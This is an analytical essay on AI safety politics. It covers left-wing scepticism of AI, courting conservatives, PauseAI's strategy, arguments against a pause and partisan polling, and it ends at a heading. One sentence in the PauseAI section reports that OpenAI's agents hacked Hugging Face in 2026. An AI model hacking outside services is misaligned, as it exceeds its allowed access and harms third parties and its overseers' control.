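An alliance would be difficult if the left thought the danger was imaginary. In *The left is missing out on AI*, published in Transformer in February 2026, Dan Kagan-Kans argues that much of the intellectual left thinks so. He quotes *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1*, all of which describe chatbots as systems that predict or rearrange text without understanding it. The novelist Cory Doctorow calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine", and Emily Bender and Alex Hanna call it a con in their book *The AI Con*.

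Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, but Kagan-Kans objects to the inference that they must therefore be trivial. Predicting text across millions of cases may force a system to build some representation of the world the text describes. Developers now also train models to give answers people prefer and to work through problems step by step. Bender argues that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, in principle, learn its meaning. Better performance could not refute this claim, because it is about what meaning is. Kagan-Kans thinks many people who repeat it have mistaken it for a claim about what AI can do.

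He offers sympathetic explanations for the mistake. Technology companies had promoted cryptocurrency for the previous decade, which hurt their credibility. Researchers who expected rapid progress tended to leave universities for companies with more computing power, so people who trust academics and distrust companies hear mostly from sceptics. When a chief executive warns that his product might destroy the world and then builds it, a newcomer may reasonably conclude that he does not believe the warning.

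Expecting AI to collapse is risky because it gives people little reason to regulate it. In autumn 2025, *n+1* said that AI progress was already slowing and predicted that it would stall and the AI bubble would burst. Within weeks, three companies released models that Kagan-Kans considers a large advance. He also cites a survey by a consultants' association in which 44% of Republican political consultants used AI for work daily, compared with 28% of Democratic ones. If that gap persists, the left could fall behind in campaigning as well as in policy.

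Kagan-Kans has shown that the dismissive view is common among prominent left-wing writers, but his evidence is a set of quotations, which doesn't measure how many left-wing voters share it. He makes exceptions for politicians, including Sanders and Bores. Bores says his constituents come to him worried about what AI can do. One historian replied to the article that humanities scholars care less about whether chatbots work than about what they have done to education. Someone can be hostile to AI precisely because it can write a passable student essay.

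The technology journalist Brian Merchant soon answered with *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He pointed out that Americans are more worried than enthusiastic about AI, that local coalitions often block data centres, and that laws to restrain AI have won majority support in states such as New York, Colorado and California. In 2023, striking actors and screenwriters won wide sympathy when they demanded limits on how studios could use AI. Merchant credits much of this to left-liberal arguments about jobs, energy and the use of artists' work without consent. He acknowledges that AI executives helped by saying publicly that they planned to automate the world's jobs.

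He also suspects that people accuse the left of ignorance to change the terms of a debate it is winning. A writer at Aftermath, replying to a similar call for the left to embrace AI, cites Merchant's view that most of this discussion serves as advertising. That may be true of some of it, but whether the technology works is a separate question. Kagan-Kans says readers are free to hate AI as long as they don't ignore it.

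Kagan-Kans and Merchant could both be right, because they are largely asking different questions. Kagan-Kans asks whether left-wing intellectuals understand what AI may become, and Merchant asks whose criticisms the public has adopted. Merchant's opposition to AI does not depend on it being revolutionary. *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026) presents AI as the latest stage in an old struggle in which employers use new machines to weaken workers.

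It is also hard to say how much credit the left deserves. In *Speaking to capital*, jodi7768 credits environmental activists with the broad opposition to data centres, because a Gallup poll found that most of the concern was environmental. But she also notes that the opposition crosses party lines, and people can worry about their water supply without hearing from an activist. Bracy, whose organisation TechEquity leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups in California, calls Merchant's case persuasive but mostly sides with the critics. She attributes much of the left's progress with the public to the industry's bad behaviour.

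In Bracy's view, progressives talk about structures such as corporate power and "surveillance capitalism", while the right talks about children, marriage and the dignity of work, the personal parts of life where people feel AI most strongly. She says Bannon made the most compelling argument for regulation she has heard. The New York Times' *The left need sharper AI politics* similarly argues that the left's alternatives are mostly signals with little agenda behind them, and that a developed left-wing politics of AI is unlikely to emerge until the technology changes the economy more drastically.

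Bracy also argues that whether AGI is close does not matter politically, since AI is already changing society. This is true of a law against automated firing, which sceptics and believers can support for the same reasons, and of a moratorium on data centres, which a person may favour because she thinks AI wastes electricity. It is much less true of a treaty to stop superintelligence, which is the measure safety advocates want most, so they could count on sceptics to support some measures but not that treaty.

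### Winning over the right

Miller thinks safety advocates have neglected conservatives who already agree with them. In *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI*, a LessWrong post about the 2025 National Conservatism conference, he argues that investors and officials who want to speed up AI have great influence over Trump. He says the best way to fight them is through conservative influencers who support AI safety, regulation, treaties or a pause. He accuses the left of assuming Trump's supporters are too stupid to understand the issue, and doubts that Anthropic would hire an openly pro-Trump candidate for its safety team, however competent.

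The conference gave him some reason for hope. According to the report from *The Verge* quoted in the post, nearly all the speakers it covered were deeply suspicious of the technology industry. Michael Toscano, who directs a conservative initiative on technology and the family, rejected the argument that America must beat China, saying that winning could mean giving up a happier future for one's children. He also proposed working with trade unions, which he said have long experience of confronting new technology. Bannon called AI a "bottomless pit" and said nobody understood its downside.

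AI was only one of many subjects at the conference. *NatCon Day 3*, Desanto's account of the final day as a student visitor, lists speeches and panels on small business, foreign policy, higher education and energy. Hawley attacked transhumanism, the hope of using technology to move beyond human limits. But the visitors later skipped a panel on technology and the family that included Toscano and went to one on energy security instead. Desanto's summary of Bannon's speech mentions China, Ukraine and the Middle East but not AI. One student's account proves little, but it suggests that people who applaud an attack on AI may be more interested in other subjects.

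Safety advocates have several reasons to want a right-wing version of their cause. Republicans held both Congress and the presidency when Miller made his case, and Trump can still veto what a Democratic Congress passes. Some also see right-wing branding as a hedge in case AI safety becomes left-wing by default, and would present a pause as a defence of the traditional way of being human. One advocate wondered whether coding the issue as conservative might be worth the drawbacks, because a later liberal administration might keep restrictions that conservatives had introduced. That would make it safer to associate the issue with the right than with the left, but the argument assumes that Democrats would not react against a Republican policy as Republicans might react against a Democratic one.

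The LessWrong commenter dr_s doubted that conservative allies would stay. He argued that many of their complaints amount to dislike of AI output that conflicts with their politics. A company could satisfy them with a chatbot designed to promote conservative values, and xAI's Grok was already an attempt at this. He also thought that Trump's movement was loyal to Trump above any principle, so a large share of the allies could leave if Trump changed his mind. He would trust the Catholic Church more because he expected its views on human dignity to be consistent.

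Miller asked how many Trump supporters dr_s had talked to about AI, and dr_s answered that he was relying on the quotations in the article and the movement's past behaviour. Those quotations partly count against him, because Trump had already endorsed Stargate, a huge AI infrastructure project, by the time of the conference, and the speakers attacked the industry anyway. Bannon has also kept up his opposition. In Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026) he calls AI the central issue of the age, and in September 2026 he was demanding curbs on it from the same stage as Sanders. But a few prominent speakers with their own audiences can disagree with Trump more easily than a Republican member of Congress can. Smith (2026), in *AI loses a Dallas debate*, reports that frontier technology is dividing the right, so Miller has allies there but also plenty of opponents.

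These allies may also want different policies. One participant in the LessWrong discussion said he would be happy for conservatives to support a halt to AGI for any reason, since allies don't have to agree on everything. Another replied that nationalists, some of whom want to leave the United Nations, were unlikely to press for joint controls with China. WYSO's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) describes this split at the Pro-Human Assembly. Sanders hoped Trump and Xi Jinping would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to stop the exchange of chips and knowledge with China and expel Chinese nationals from American laboratories.

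Another reader of *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* had expected AI safety to split between nationalists and internationalists, and noted that almost half of potential voters for Reform UK, a right-wing British party, support climate action. If that reader is right, the best ally depends on the policy. Advocates who think a national ban would be enough can work with Bannon, but those who think a ban is useless without China need allies who will accept an international agreement, and will find more of them on the left. Nationalist allies could make a treaty harder, because Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, opposes a moratorium on the grounds that China would overtake the United States.

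Speaking to conservatives in their own terms also requires some honesty. At the conference, Miller compared superintelligent systems to immigrants who would never assimilate, and attacked the industry's atheism and transhumanism. A sympathetic reader later asked whether he actually opposed atheism and transhumanism, and said it would be a little manipulative to pretend to. Miller replied that he had been an atheist for decades and was now agnostic, and that he accepted modest genetic selection but not the replacement of humanity by machines. Leicht warns, in a summary of an earlier post on the blog *Threading the Needle*, that transparent opportunism can hurt AI policy on both sides. Moral reframing is safest for advocates who already hold the values they appeal to.

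### What each strategy predicts

If the "second cause" argument is right, people should trust a safety organisation less after they learn its views on unrelated issues, and those who disagree with them should lose the most trust. The partisan gap should also stay small when both parties have prominent champions of regulation, even if AI becomes a major public issue. If the gap grew just as fast with such champions as without them, that would suggest that advocates' discipline makes little difference.

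If the reasoning behind the low-salience strategy is right, growing attention will widen the gap between the parties whatever advocates do. Bills on obscure technical questions should also pass more often, and with more support from both parties, than bills on issues in the news. Leicht's argument would be weaker if public anger produced a precise law on frontier development, or if years of quiet negotiation produced nothing beyond what the companies had already agreed to do.

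People who want to side with the left are betting that Democratic power will slow frontier development itself, not just protect workers and delay data centres. They also need the votes they gain on the left to outweigh any backlash from Republicans against a cause tied to Democrats. Finally, they need left-wing sceptics to start treating AI as a powerful technology as it spreads, rather than waiting for the bubble to burst.

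The case for courting the right depends on whether conservative opponents of AI would keep opposing the industry even when Trump praises it and companies offer them chatbots that reflect their values. For advocates who want a treaty, the hardest test is whether those conservatives would accept limits on American companies as part of a deal with China.

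## The case for a popular movement to pause AI

PauseAI, a campaign group that began in 2023, thinks sympathetic politicians already exist but face too much political risk to act until more voters demand it. It therefore wants to build a movement around one demand, a pause on developing advanced general-purpose AI, secured by a binding international treaty. Campaigners who court Sanders or Bannon, by contrast, assume that safety depends on finding the right politicians.

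### Why campaigners turned to the public

Before 2023, most people in AI safety worked quietly. They did technical research, joined AI companies or advised officials, partly because the public thought the danger was science fiction. ChatGPT and an open letter from the Future of Life Institute made the subject respectable. The letter drew more than 30,000 signatures, but also sharp criticism from others who worked on AI policy. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes an emerging conflict of identity between people who worry about AI's existing harms and people who fear future systems.

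That year, some American campaigners argued that safety advocates should protest as well as negotiate. They thought the public would find outsiders easier to understand than insiders. If a researcher says that AI could kill everyone and then takes a job at a company building it, her neighbours may decide that she is insincere, or that her company wants rules to keep out its rivals. A protester outside the company's offices has no such contradiction to explain. She also doesn't depend on the company for her salary or access to its models, so she has less reason to adopt its view of the risks.

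These campaigners modeled their approach on the animal welfare movement. The Humane League seeks voluntary commitments from food companies but also holds protests, and more radical groups break into farms at night to film the animals. Companies are more willing to make a deal when they fear something worse.

Insiders who leave AI companies have also been good recruiters. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, about 100 people a week were volunteering for PauseAI after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026. In the week that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, 681 people volunteered.

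The 2023 campaigners thought politicisation was the biggest danger. They imagined Trump adopting the slogan "Pause AI" and his opponents backing faster AI in response. The outcome so far is closer to the opposite. Trump supports the industry, and the best-known moratorium bill came from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez.

### What voters would change

The fullest account of PauseAI's reasoning is in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a mid-2026 appeal for funds by da Rui and the group's chief executive, Fournes. They describe a member of the European Parliament (MEP) who hears an excellent briefing on catastrophic risk, believes it and does nothing. Acting would annoy an industry that her government is courting and put her ahead of colleagues who would rather wait. She also has nothing to gain, because her constituents write to her about other things.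 They argue that a better briefing wouldn't change this, but six months of letters from voters might, because she could then defend acting as what her constituents wanted.

The letters don't need to be well argued, because experts make the case. They show how many voters care enough to spend time on the issue and might remember it at the next election.

A visible movement would also make it safer to warn about AI. Fournes used to work in finance, where he saw that a fund manager who loses money along with everyone else keeps his clients, while one who loses alone is ruined. A politician who is alone in warning about AI takes a similar risk with her reputation. Once enough respectable people say the same thing, she can share the blame if they turn out to be wrong.

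Da Rui and Fournes see public pressure as only part of what it would take to produce a treaty. Experts would also have to agree that a pause was right, and policy organisations would have to work out how to verify one. PauseAI expects its chance to come suddenly, after some shock, and thinks only a movement already in place could use it.

The imaginary MEP has a real counterpart in Saskia Bricmont, who told PauseAI in Brussels in February 2026 that she agreed with it but needed more public support. Her remark is weak evidence, because a politician who doesn't want to act can say the same thing to avoid giving offence. PauseAI is also weakest where public pressure would matter most. In mid-2026 it had no organised presence in Asia, and PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders. Da Rui and Fournes answer that a treaty needs many governments, including one with the standing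 to convene the others, as Britain did for the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. European voters could help start talks that way, but they can't make the US or China sign a treaty.

### Making a pause attractive

PauseAI's *Communication Strategy*, an older page of advice for volunteers, starts from the problem that the group's warning about AI sounds crazy. It advises volunteers to cite the leading AI scientists who share the warning, use simple words and admit that nobody can predict the future. It also advises them to show their own fear and anger, since this allows listeners to feel the same, but to offer hope as well, because people who feel doomed do nothing.

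The page connects extinction with things people already dislike by advising volunteers to acknowledge deepfakes, job losses and surveillance, and to say that more powerful systems will make them all worse. A listener who doubts the extinction argument then has another reason to support the pause.

The hope of pausing AI depends on the claim that superhuman AI is not inevitable. Building it takes many highly paid engineers and special chips that only a few companies make, so governments have ways to intervene. PauseAI also points out that countries have already banned blinding laser weapons and the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

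Those bans show that rival countries can give up a technology, but ozone-destroying chemicals and blinding lasers were easier to give up than AI would be. Manufacturers could replace the chemicals with others, and no government expected the lasers to transform its economy. Da Rui and Fournes also concede that countries agreed to past moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong popular movement. They think an AI moratorium needs such a movement because companies and governments have much stronger reasons to keep developing AI. If they are right, the precedents offer little evidence that a movement can overcome those reasons.

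The 2026 appeal keeps much of the older advice, including the refusal to back a party. The biggest change is its focus on who does the persuading. Da Rui and Fournes cite research on Freedom Summer, a risky civil rights campaign, which found that applicants with ties to other participants were more likely to take part, and that the strength of their convictions mattered less. The appeal calls for each organiser to train others, who then recruit people they know. Some of the difference may reflect the audience, since the older page was written for volunteers and the newer appeal for funders.

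PauseAI has also made present harms more prominent. Its second international campaign, "AI is not just coming for your job", uses the fear of unemployment to start a conversation about extinction. Yet compared with the older page, da Rui and Fournes try harder to keep their distance from people who dislike AI in general. The older page was mostly about avoiding hypocrisy. It allowed volunteers to use AI for research but not to publish anything AI had made.

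A commenter on *What happens after we stop AI*, a LessWrong post, doubts that a message like "Stop AI" can rally many people, because it offers only the prospect of things getting worse more slowly. The commenter prefers how Mamdani talked about affordability, telling voters that they could have nice things. PauseAI only partly answers this objection, because it gives people hope that they can prevent a disaster but says little about how they would live afterwards.

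### Keeping the movement on course

Da Rui and Fournes list several ways growth could ruin the movement. The public might decide that the movement opposes all technology, another cause might take over a chapter, or violent people might join. Da Rui and Fournes think violence could be catastrophic and promise to disown anyone who advocates it.

PauseAI protects itself mainly through how it is organised. National chapters choose their own activities but must accept a common mission, charter and code of conduct, and the central organisation can withdraw their right to use the name. Its communications director handles important press inquiries. PauseAI also chooses language and partners acceptable across mainstream politics. It wants its protests to be "mainstream-coded", so that they show how many people care without looking like a rebellion.

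These rules control what chapters say, but people join for their own reasons. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of its recruits care much less about extinction than about other complaints, though volunteers keep steering politicians back to extinction. Protesters at a march in Britain in November 2026 seem to have kept to the message. Those quoted in Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* all spoke of extinction or losing control of AI, and one explained that this was separate from his concerns about cybersecurity. Because reporters choose whom to quote, these protesters may not represent the whole march.

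PauseAI has even less control over other groups. Readers of the appeal doubted that the public would distinguish PauseAI from PauseAI US, and one complained that the American leader's combative social media posts damage the shared name. Pull The Plug, a British group with about 300 members, disrupts industry events, a tactic that other AI campaigns have rejected.

On 20 October 2026, a coalition held a walkout across the United States to "Freeze AI". Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement, National Nurses United and Schools Drop ICE among the partners, but no obviously conservative organisation. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports that protesters wanted a freeze on rapid AI development and more thoughtful regulation from Congress. Many conservatives could support those demands, but a Republican who saw the list of partners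 could easily take freezing AI for a left-wing cause, however carefully PauseAI picks its own allies.

### The record PauseAI claims

By its own account, PauseAI ran on less than $600,000 in total between 2023 and mid-2026. It claims groups in more than 15 countries, thousands of supporters and about 200 applications to volunteer each month. Its list of achievements includes the following:

- About 300 people joined its London march in February 2026, which it calls the largest AI safety protest until then. Only a handful had come to its first protest, in May 2023.
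- Eight MEPs attended its conference at the European Parliament that month. PauseAI says the event led Brando Benifei, one of the MEPs responsible for the EU's AI Act, to suggest conditional restrictions on development above certain levels of capability.
- Twelve chapters campaigned together around an AI summit in India, and supporters in fourteen countries sent thousands of emails to their representatives.
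- The British chapter persuaded 60 policymakers to sign an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The company had not given Britain's AI Security Institute early access to one of its models, and it did so for a later model a couple of months after the letter.
- The German chapter briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag and collected 152 professors' signatures on a call for "red lines".

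Press reports also put the February march at more than 300 people. Most of the other items describe activity rather than its effects. The letter to Hassabis came closest to changing what a company did, but Google may have had other reasons for acting. None of these achievements slowed a training run, and da Rui and Fournes don't say they did. They claim to have laid the foundations of an organisation that can respond to a crisis. Fournes is more than 80% confident that ten times the resources could turn it into a large, effective movement in under two years.

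In the summer and autumn of 2026, they got something like the crisis they had been waiting for. Yet News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) puts the crowd at the November march in the "hundreds", the same word PauseAI used for the crowd in February. The surge in sign-ups had not yet produced an obviously larger crowd, though one march is a crude measure and new volunteers need time to become organisers.

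### Good policy and bad politics

Clare (2023), in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, thinks pause campaigners could learn from people who block new housing. Those people ask for affordable homes that suit the neighbourhood and spare the wildlife, and rarely say they oppose houses. If no builder can meet the conditions, nothing gets built. The Campaign to Protect Rural England, whose name few English people could object to, helped shape a strict planning system in the 1940s. Clare would similarly require AI companies to undergo independent audits, compensate displaced workers and prove a model is safe before releasing it, or perhaps before training it.

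Public opinion at the time gave this some support. The research group Rethink Priorities estimated in 2023 that 51% of Americans supported a pause on AI research and 25% opposed it. Regulation was more popular, with 70% wanting an AI regulator like the one for food and drugs. One reader pointed out that campaigners against nuclear power and genetically modified crops had openly opposed those technologies. Miller, who valued the pause campaign mainly for stigmatising the industry, disagreed with Clare about the goal.

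Other pause supporters think moderate proposals have failed. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would mainly have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, undergo annual audits and protect whistleblowers. AI companies fought it hard, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. These supporters argue that if companies resist even mild rules this hard, advocates may as well ask for the pause they want. One veto is weak evidence for that, because the companies might have fought a pause much harder.

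A demand that fails can also be useful if it makes smaller ones look reasonable. The protest group Extinction Rebellion called for Britain to reach net-zero emissions by 2025, and some campaigners credit it with bringing the official target of 2050 into the mainstream. Leicht replies in *Press Play To Continue* that this works only when moderates share the radicals' goal. Within hours of the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill in spring 2026, moderate Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected its whole premise. Benifei's suggestion may be a European counterexample, if PauseAI is right about what prompted it.

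### What a coalition would agree on

Leicht doubts that people who dislike AI for different reasons could pass a good pause. The idea's main champions are on the populist left and right, and earlier proposals that Sanders and Hawley shared, such as a cap on credit-card interest, have made no progress in Congress. Moderates can also condemn a pause to show that they aren't against technology.

Leicht is more worried about what would happen if the coalition won. Groups concerned about jobs or the environment have more supporters and stronger lobbies than people who fear extinction, so they would settle the details. Politicians would want a victory before the presidential primaries, and a treaty would take much longer, so Leicht expects them to halt construction at home and promise to deal with other countries later. Chips, money and researchers would then move abroad, and development would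 resume where democratic voters had less control over it. He therefore thinks a partial pause would be worse than none, whereas a climate campaigner can welcome almost any cut in emissions.

The left already disagrees about the details. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) calls blocking data centres a tempting shortcut and argues for democratic oversight of how AI develops. It also reports that moratoria had been proposed in at least twelve states, and that Maine's legislature passed one before the governor vetoed it. Local restrictions are therefore advancing much faster than any treaty, as Leicht would predict.

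PauseAI answers that it asks for a treaty and never for one country to pause alone. But Congress would decide how to respond to the public anger. Whether Leicht's fear is justified depends largely on how quickly the industry could move abroad. If rebuilding there took many years, a national moratorium might give negotiators time, but it would give them very little if other countries had sites and electricity ready.

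A reader of PauseAI's appeal relayed a related fear that more skilful political actors would take over the movement. Reformers created the Interstate Commerce Commission to restrain American railways, but the railways may have ended up using it to suppress competition. AI companies could likewise set up a body that banned their rivals' research and approved their own. PauseAI replied that a precise demand, carefully drafted policies and members who expect such tricks would make a takeover harder. An Australian volunteer added that concern about AI is rising, so someone will try to use it whether or not PauseAI exists.

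### Whether activism drives away experts

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, also wanted AI to develop more slowly, but he worried about what pause activism would do to AI safety researchers. He described two possible futures and admitted exaggerating both.

In the future he prefers, safety researchers know more about the newest systems than anyone else. The best young engineers seek them out because they have the most interesting conversations. They hold hackathons, swap ideas and learn how models behave by using them constantly. When the public eventually demands regulation, governments can recruit from a large group of competent people who are reasonable about the risks.

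In the other future, AI safety comes to resemble environmentalism. It reaches more people but repels many of the experts it needs. Activists tell AI researchers that they are worse than Hitler, which Ngo says happened to a friend. Some members feel guilty about paying for ChatGPT, some exaggerate the dangers of current models to win support, and many despair. Activists obstruct research that could make AI safer because it might also help the companies, just as some environmentalists oppose nuclear power. They win laws, but with many loopholes, because the movement cared more about making a statement than about the details.

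Pause advocacy could therefore lead to a worse response to AI even if it won over the public. Ngo asked campaigners to think about the culture they were creating and to keep the first future possible, but he didn't ask them to stop.

One reader rewrote the two futures with the outcomes reversed. In this version, the researchers progress too slowly and draw more talent into building AI, while the activists form a broad coalition, win national laws and attract huge sums for solutions, as the climate movement did. Ngo replied that money helps safety research less than clean energy, because progress in safety is harder to measure. Another reader thought Ngo had offered a false choice, since researchers could accept whatever activists had right and reject the rest.

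Ngo's evidence is a few anecdotes, and later events have only partly tested his argument. Protesters have chanted that Hassabis and Amodei are reckless, which one critic called juvenile and another thought tame for a protest. But activism has not put off every expert. Fournes spent about ten years in deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, before joining PauseAI. Amodei and Altman both endorsed a slower pace in September 2026. Activists may have had nothing to do with that, but they had not made slowing down unacceptable to the people who run the companies.

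### The case against stopping at all

People who want AI to advance faster see campaigns like this as a threat to prosperity and national strength, as the White House official did when he attacked New York's moratorium. In a post on a conservative blog, *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, Eastman (2026) questions whether the alarm behind the September protests was genuine. Formosa Deportiva gives that doubt a little support by reporting that technology insiders fund several of the campaigns and that Pull The Plug's backer is anonymous. But hundreds of people volunteered for PauseAI after alarming events the campaigners did not arrange.

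Leicht makes a more careful case for continuing AI development on its present course without speeding it up. Several private companies compete at the frontier, democracies control most of the supply chain, and current hardware limits keep progress gradual. He considers this better than anyone could reasonably have expected. If a pause broke up the industry, its eventual replacement might be more secretive and less democratic.

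In *AI pause will likely backfire*, the AI researcher Belrose (2023) argues that a pause would also harm safety research. Some promising methods use AI models to criticise and correct the output of other models, so safety and capability work are almost inseparable. Belrose would oppose even a pause that every country joined, because a global government strong enough to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny. Another participant in the debate thought this overestimated the force required, since ordinary regulation has stifled single industries without disrupting the rest of society. The force required depends on the hardware needed to train a dangerous system. Inspectors can watch a limited number of buildings while training requires enormous data centres, but they would have to watch everyone if it became possible on ordinary computers.

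## Whether Americans' views of AI follow their party

A pause would be easier to win if voters in both parties wanted it, so it matters how partisan their views of AI have already become. Until 2025, Republicans worried about AI more than Democrats did, but now Democrats worry more. The reversal suggests that party has begun to shape people's views. But the partisan gap is small on many questions, neither party's voters are keen on AI, and Democrats use it more at work even though they like it less.

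### How the parties changed places

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) gives these percentages for "more concerned than excited", counting independents who lean towards a party as members of it:

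| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats | Democrats minus Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 31 | −14 |
| 2022 | 38 | 45 | 31 | −14 |
| 2023 | 52 | 59 | 46 | −13 |
| 2024 | 51 | 55 | 46 | −9 |
| 2025 | 50 | 50 | 51 | +1 |
| 2026 | 52 | 49 | 56 | +7 |

Nationally, concern about AI stood at 52% in both 2023 and 2026, but over that period it fell by 10 points among Republicans and rose by 10 among Democrats. Between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT spread, concern had risen by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats, which left the gap between them almost unchanged. Both parties seem to have reacted to the technology in the same way at first and moved apart later.

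The share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited about AI fell between 2023 and 2026. Almost all of that fall was matched by a rise in the share who were equally concerned and excited, from 31% to 40%. The share who were more excited than concerned barely changed, from 9% to 10%.

Most of the change came from the ideological ends of the parties. Concern rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in 2026 among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. Pew found no significant change among moderate and conservative Democrats or among moderate and liberal Republicans.

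Democrats also became more likely to expect AI to reduce jobs, while Republicans' views barely changed. In 2024, 58% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Two years later, 75% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought so.

Other polls show a similar reversal. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident in late 2024 that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, confidence had fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to 56% among Republicans, while overall confidence had barely changed from 46%.

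Republicans and Democrats have also begun to rate AI companies differently. The Axios Harris Poll 100 scores the reputations of the most visible brands in America. OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026). The differences for Nvidia, Meta, TikTok and X also widened. John Gerzema, who runs the Harris Poll, said that big technology companies had seemed left-leaning for a decade but that the AI firms, except for Anthropic, had shifted to the right.

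Anthropic's score differed by only one point between the parties, even though it had infuriated the Trump administration earlier in 2026 by refusing to remove safeguards against using its AI for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. If Republican voters disliked every company that quarrelled with their president, Anthropic should have scored worse with them. It ranked 15th of the 100 companies, against 68th for OpenAI, so neither party can have marked it down very much. This rules out two large partisan reactions cancelling out, with Republicans marking Anthropic down for defying Trump and Democrats marking it down for building AI. Most people had probably not heard of the quarrel or did not care about it.

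### Party cues and rival explanations

Party cues would produce roughly the pattern in Pew's figures. Committed liberals and conservatives tend to follow politics closely, so they learn early where their side stands on AI, while moderates who seldom watch the news may not know that the two sides differ. The timing of Democrats' concern fits this explanation. It did not change between 2023 and 2024, then rose by five points in each of the next two years, after Trump had returned to office and embraced the industry. The timing fits less well for Republicans, whose concern had already fallen by four points in 2024, while Joe Biden was president.

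Even if leaders are responsible, the polls cannot show which ones. A liberal who became more worried in 2025 would give the same answer whether they had followed Sanders or reacted against Trump.

A Democrat may have lost trust in the government that supervises AI while thinking much the same about the technology. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. In a poll reported in CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, Democrats and independents were doubtful and Republicans were about evenly split.

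In a survey early in 2026 by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, 37% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans expected AI to harm the effectiveness of government over the next ten years, a gap of 15 points (*AI Topline*, 2026). The gap was almost as wide for the creative arts, which 50% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to harm. The government does not run the creative arts, so distrust of Trump's administration probably explains only part of Democrats' concern. That part might shrink under a Democratic president even if nobody changed their mind about AI.

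Another possible explanation is that people changed party but kept their views of AI. Imagine two parties of equal size that start from Pew's 2023 figures, with 59 of every 100 Republicans and 46 of every 100 Democrats mostly concerned about AI. If ten concerned Republicans became Democrats and ten unconcerned Democrats became Republicans, the figures would be 49 and 56, as in 2026, and the national figure would stay the same. But a tenth of each party would have to switch within three years, and the switchers would all have to be concerned Republicans or unconcerned Democrats, at a time when very few voters treated AI as a reason to choose a party. Switching may have contributed, but it is unlikely to explain most of the change.

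Age could matter too. Axios suggests that the Democratic shift partly reflects young people's fear of losing entry-level jobs, because younger voters lean left. In its poll, 42% of Generation Z expected AI to harm the job prospects and wages of people like them, more than in any older generation. This fear might explain why Democrats became more worried, but party cues or trust in the party in power can explain both that shift and why conservative Republicans became less worried, which age does not explain.

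### Shared goals and partisan disputes

The gap between the parties looks much wider when pollsters ask how fast AI is developing. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September survey of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. In the survey, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly in the United States. This 22-point gap is three times the one in Pew's question about daily life. Among all adults, 64% answered "too fast" and 8% "too slow".

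Yet the parties agreed on several goals of AI policy. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave each answer. The parties also agreed on promoting innovation, which roughly half of adults considered highly important. Competing with China and growing the economy mattered more to Republicans, while limiting environmental harm mattered more to Democrats.

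Voters therefore seem to divide over AI when a question involves an older dispute, such as the environment or China, or one on which Trump has taken a side, such as whether to slow down. No party leader argues that AI should escape human control, so voters get no cue from their leaders to divide on that question. But people agree on a goal more easily when they don't have to give anything up for it, and the survey did not ask what they would give up for human control. A Republican who wants human control may still oppose a pause because he thinks China would benefit.

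Republicans and Democrats can share a worry about AI's environmental impact and still disagree about policy. Earlier in September, PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) presented growing concern about that impact as common ground. In the AP-NORC survey two weeks later, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to want the government to give the problem high priority.

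Neither party has convinced voters that it would handle AI better. In April, Fox News (2026) found that 51% of registered voters preferred the Democrats on AI and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. In September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that independents preferred the Democrats on AI and that 71% of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails.

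These small leads depend partly on the answers a poll offers. AP-NORC let respondents reject both parties, and 39% did so, while 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their party would do better. In the Fox poll, where nearly everyone picked a side, 84% of Republicans chose their own party. Voters may choose their party on AI out of habit, without any particular faith in its policy.

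### Who uses AI at work

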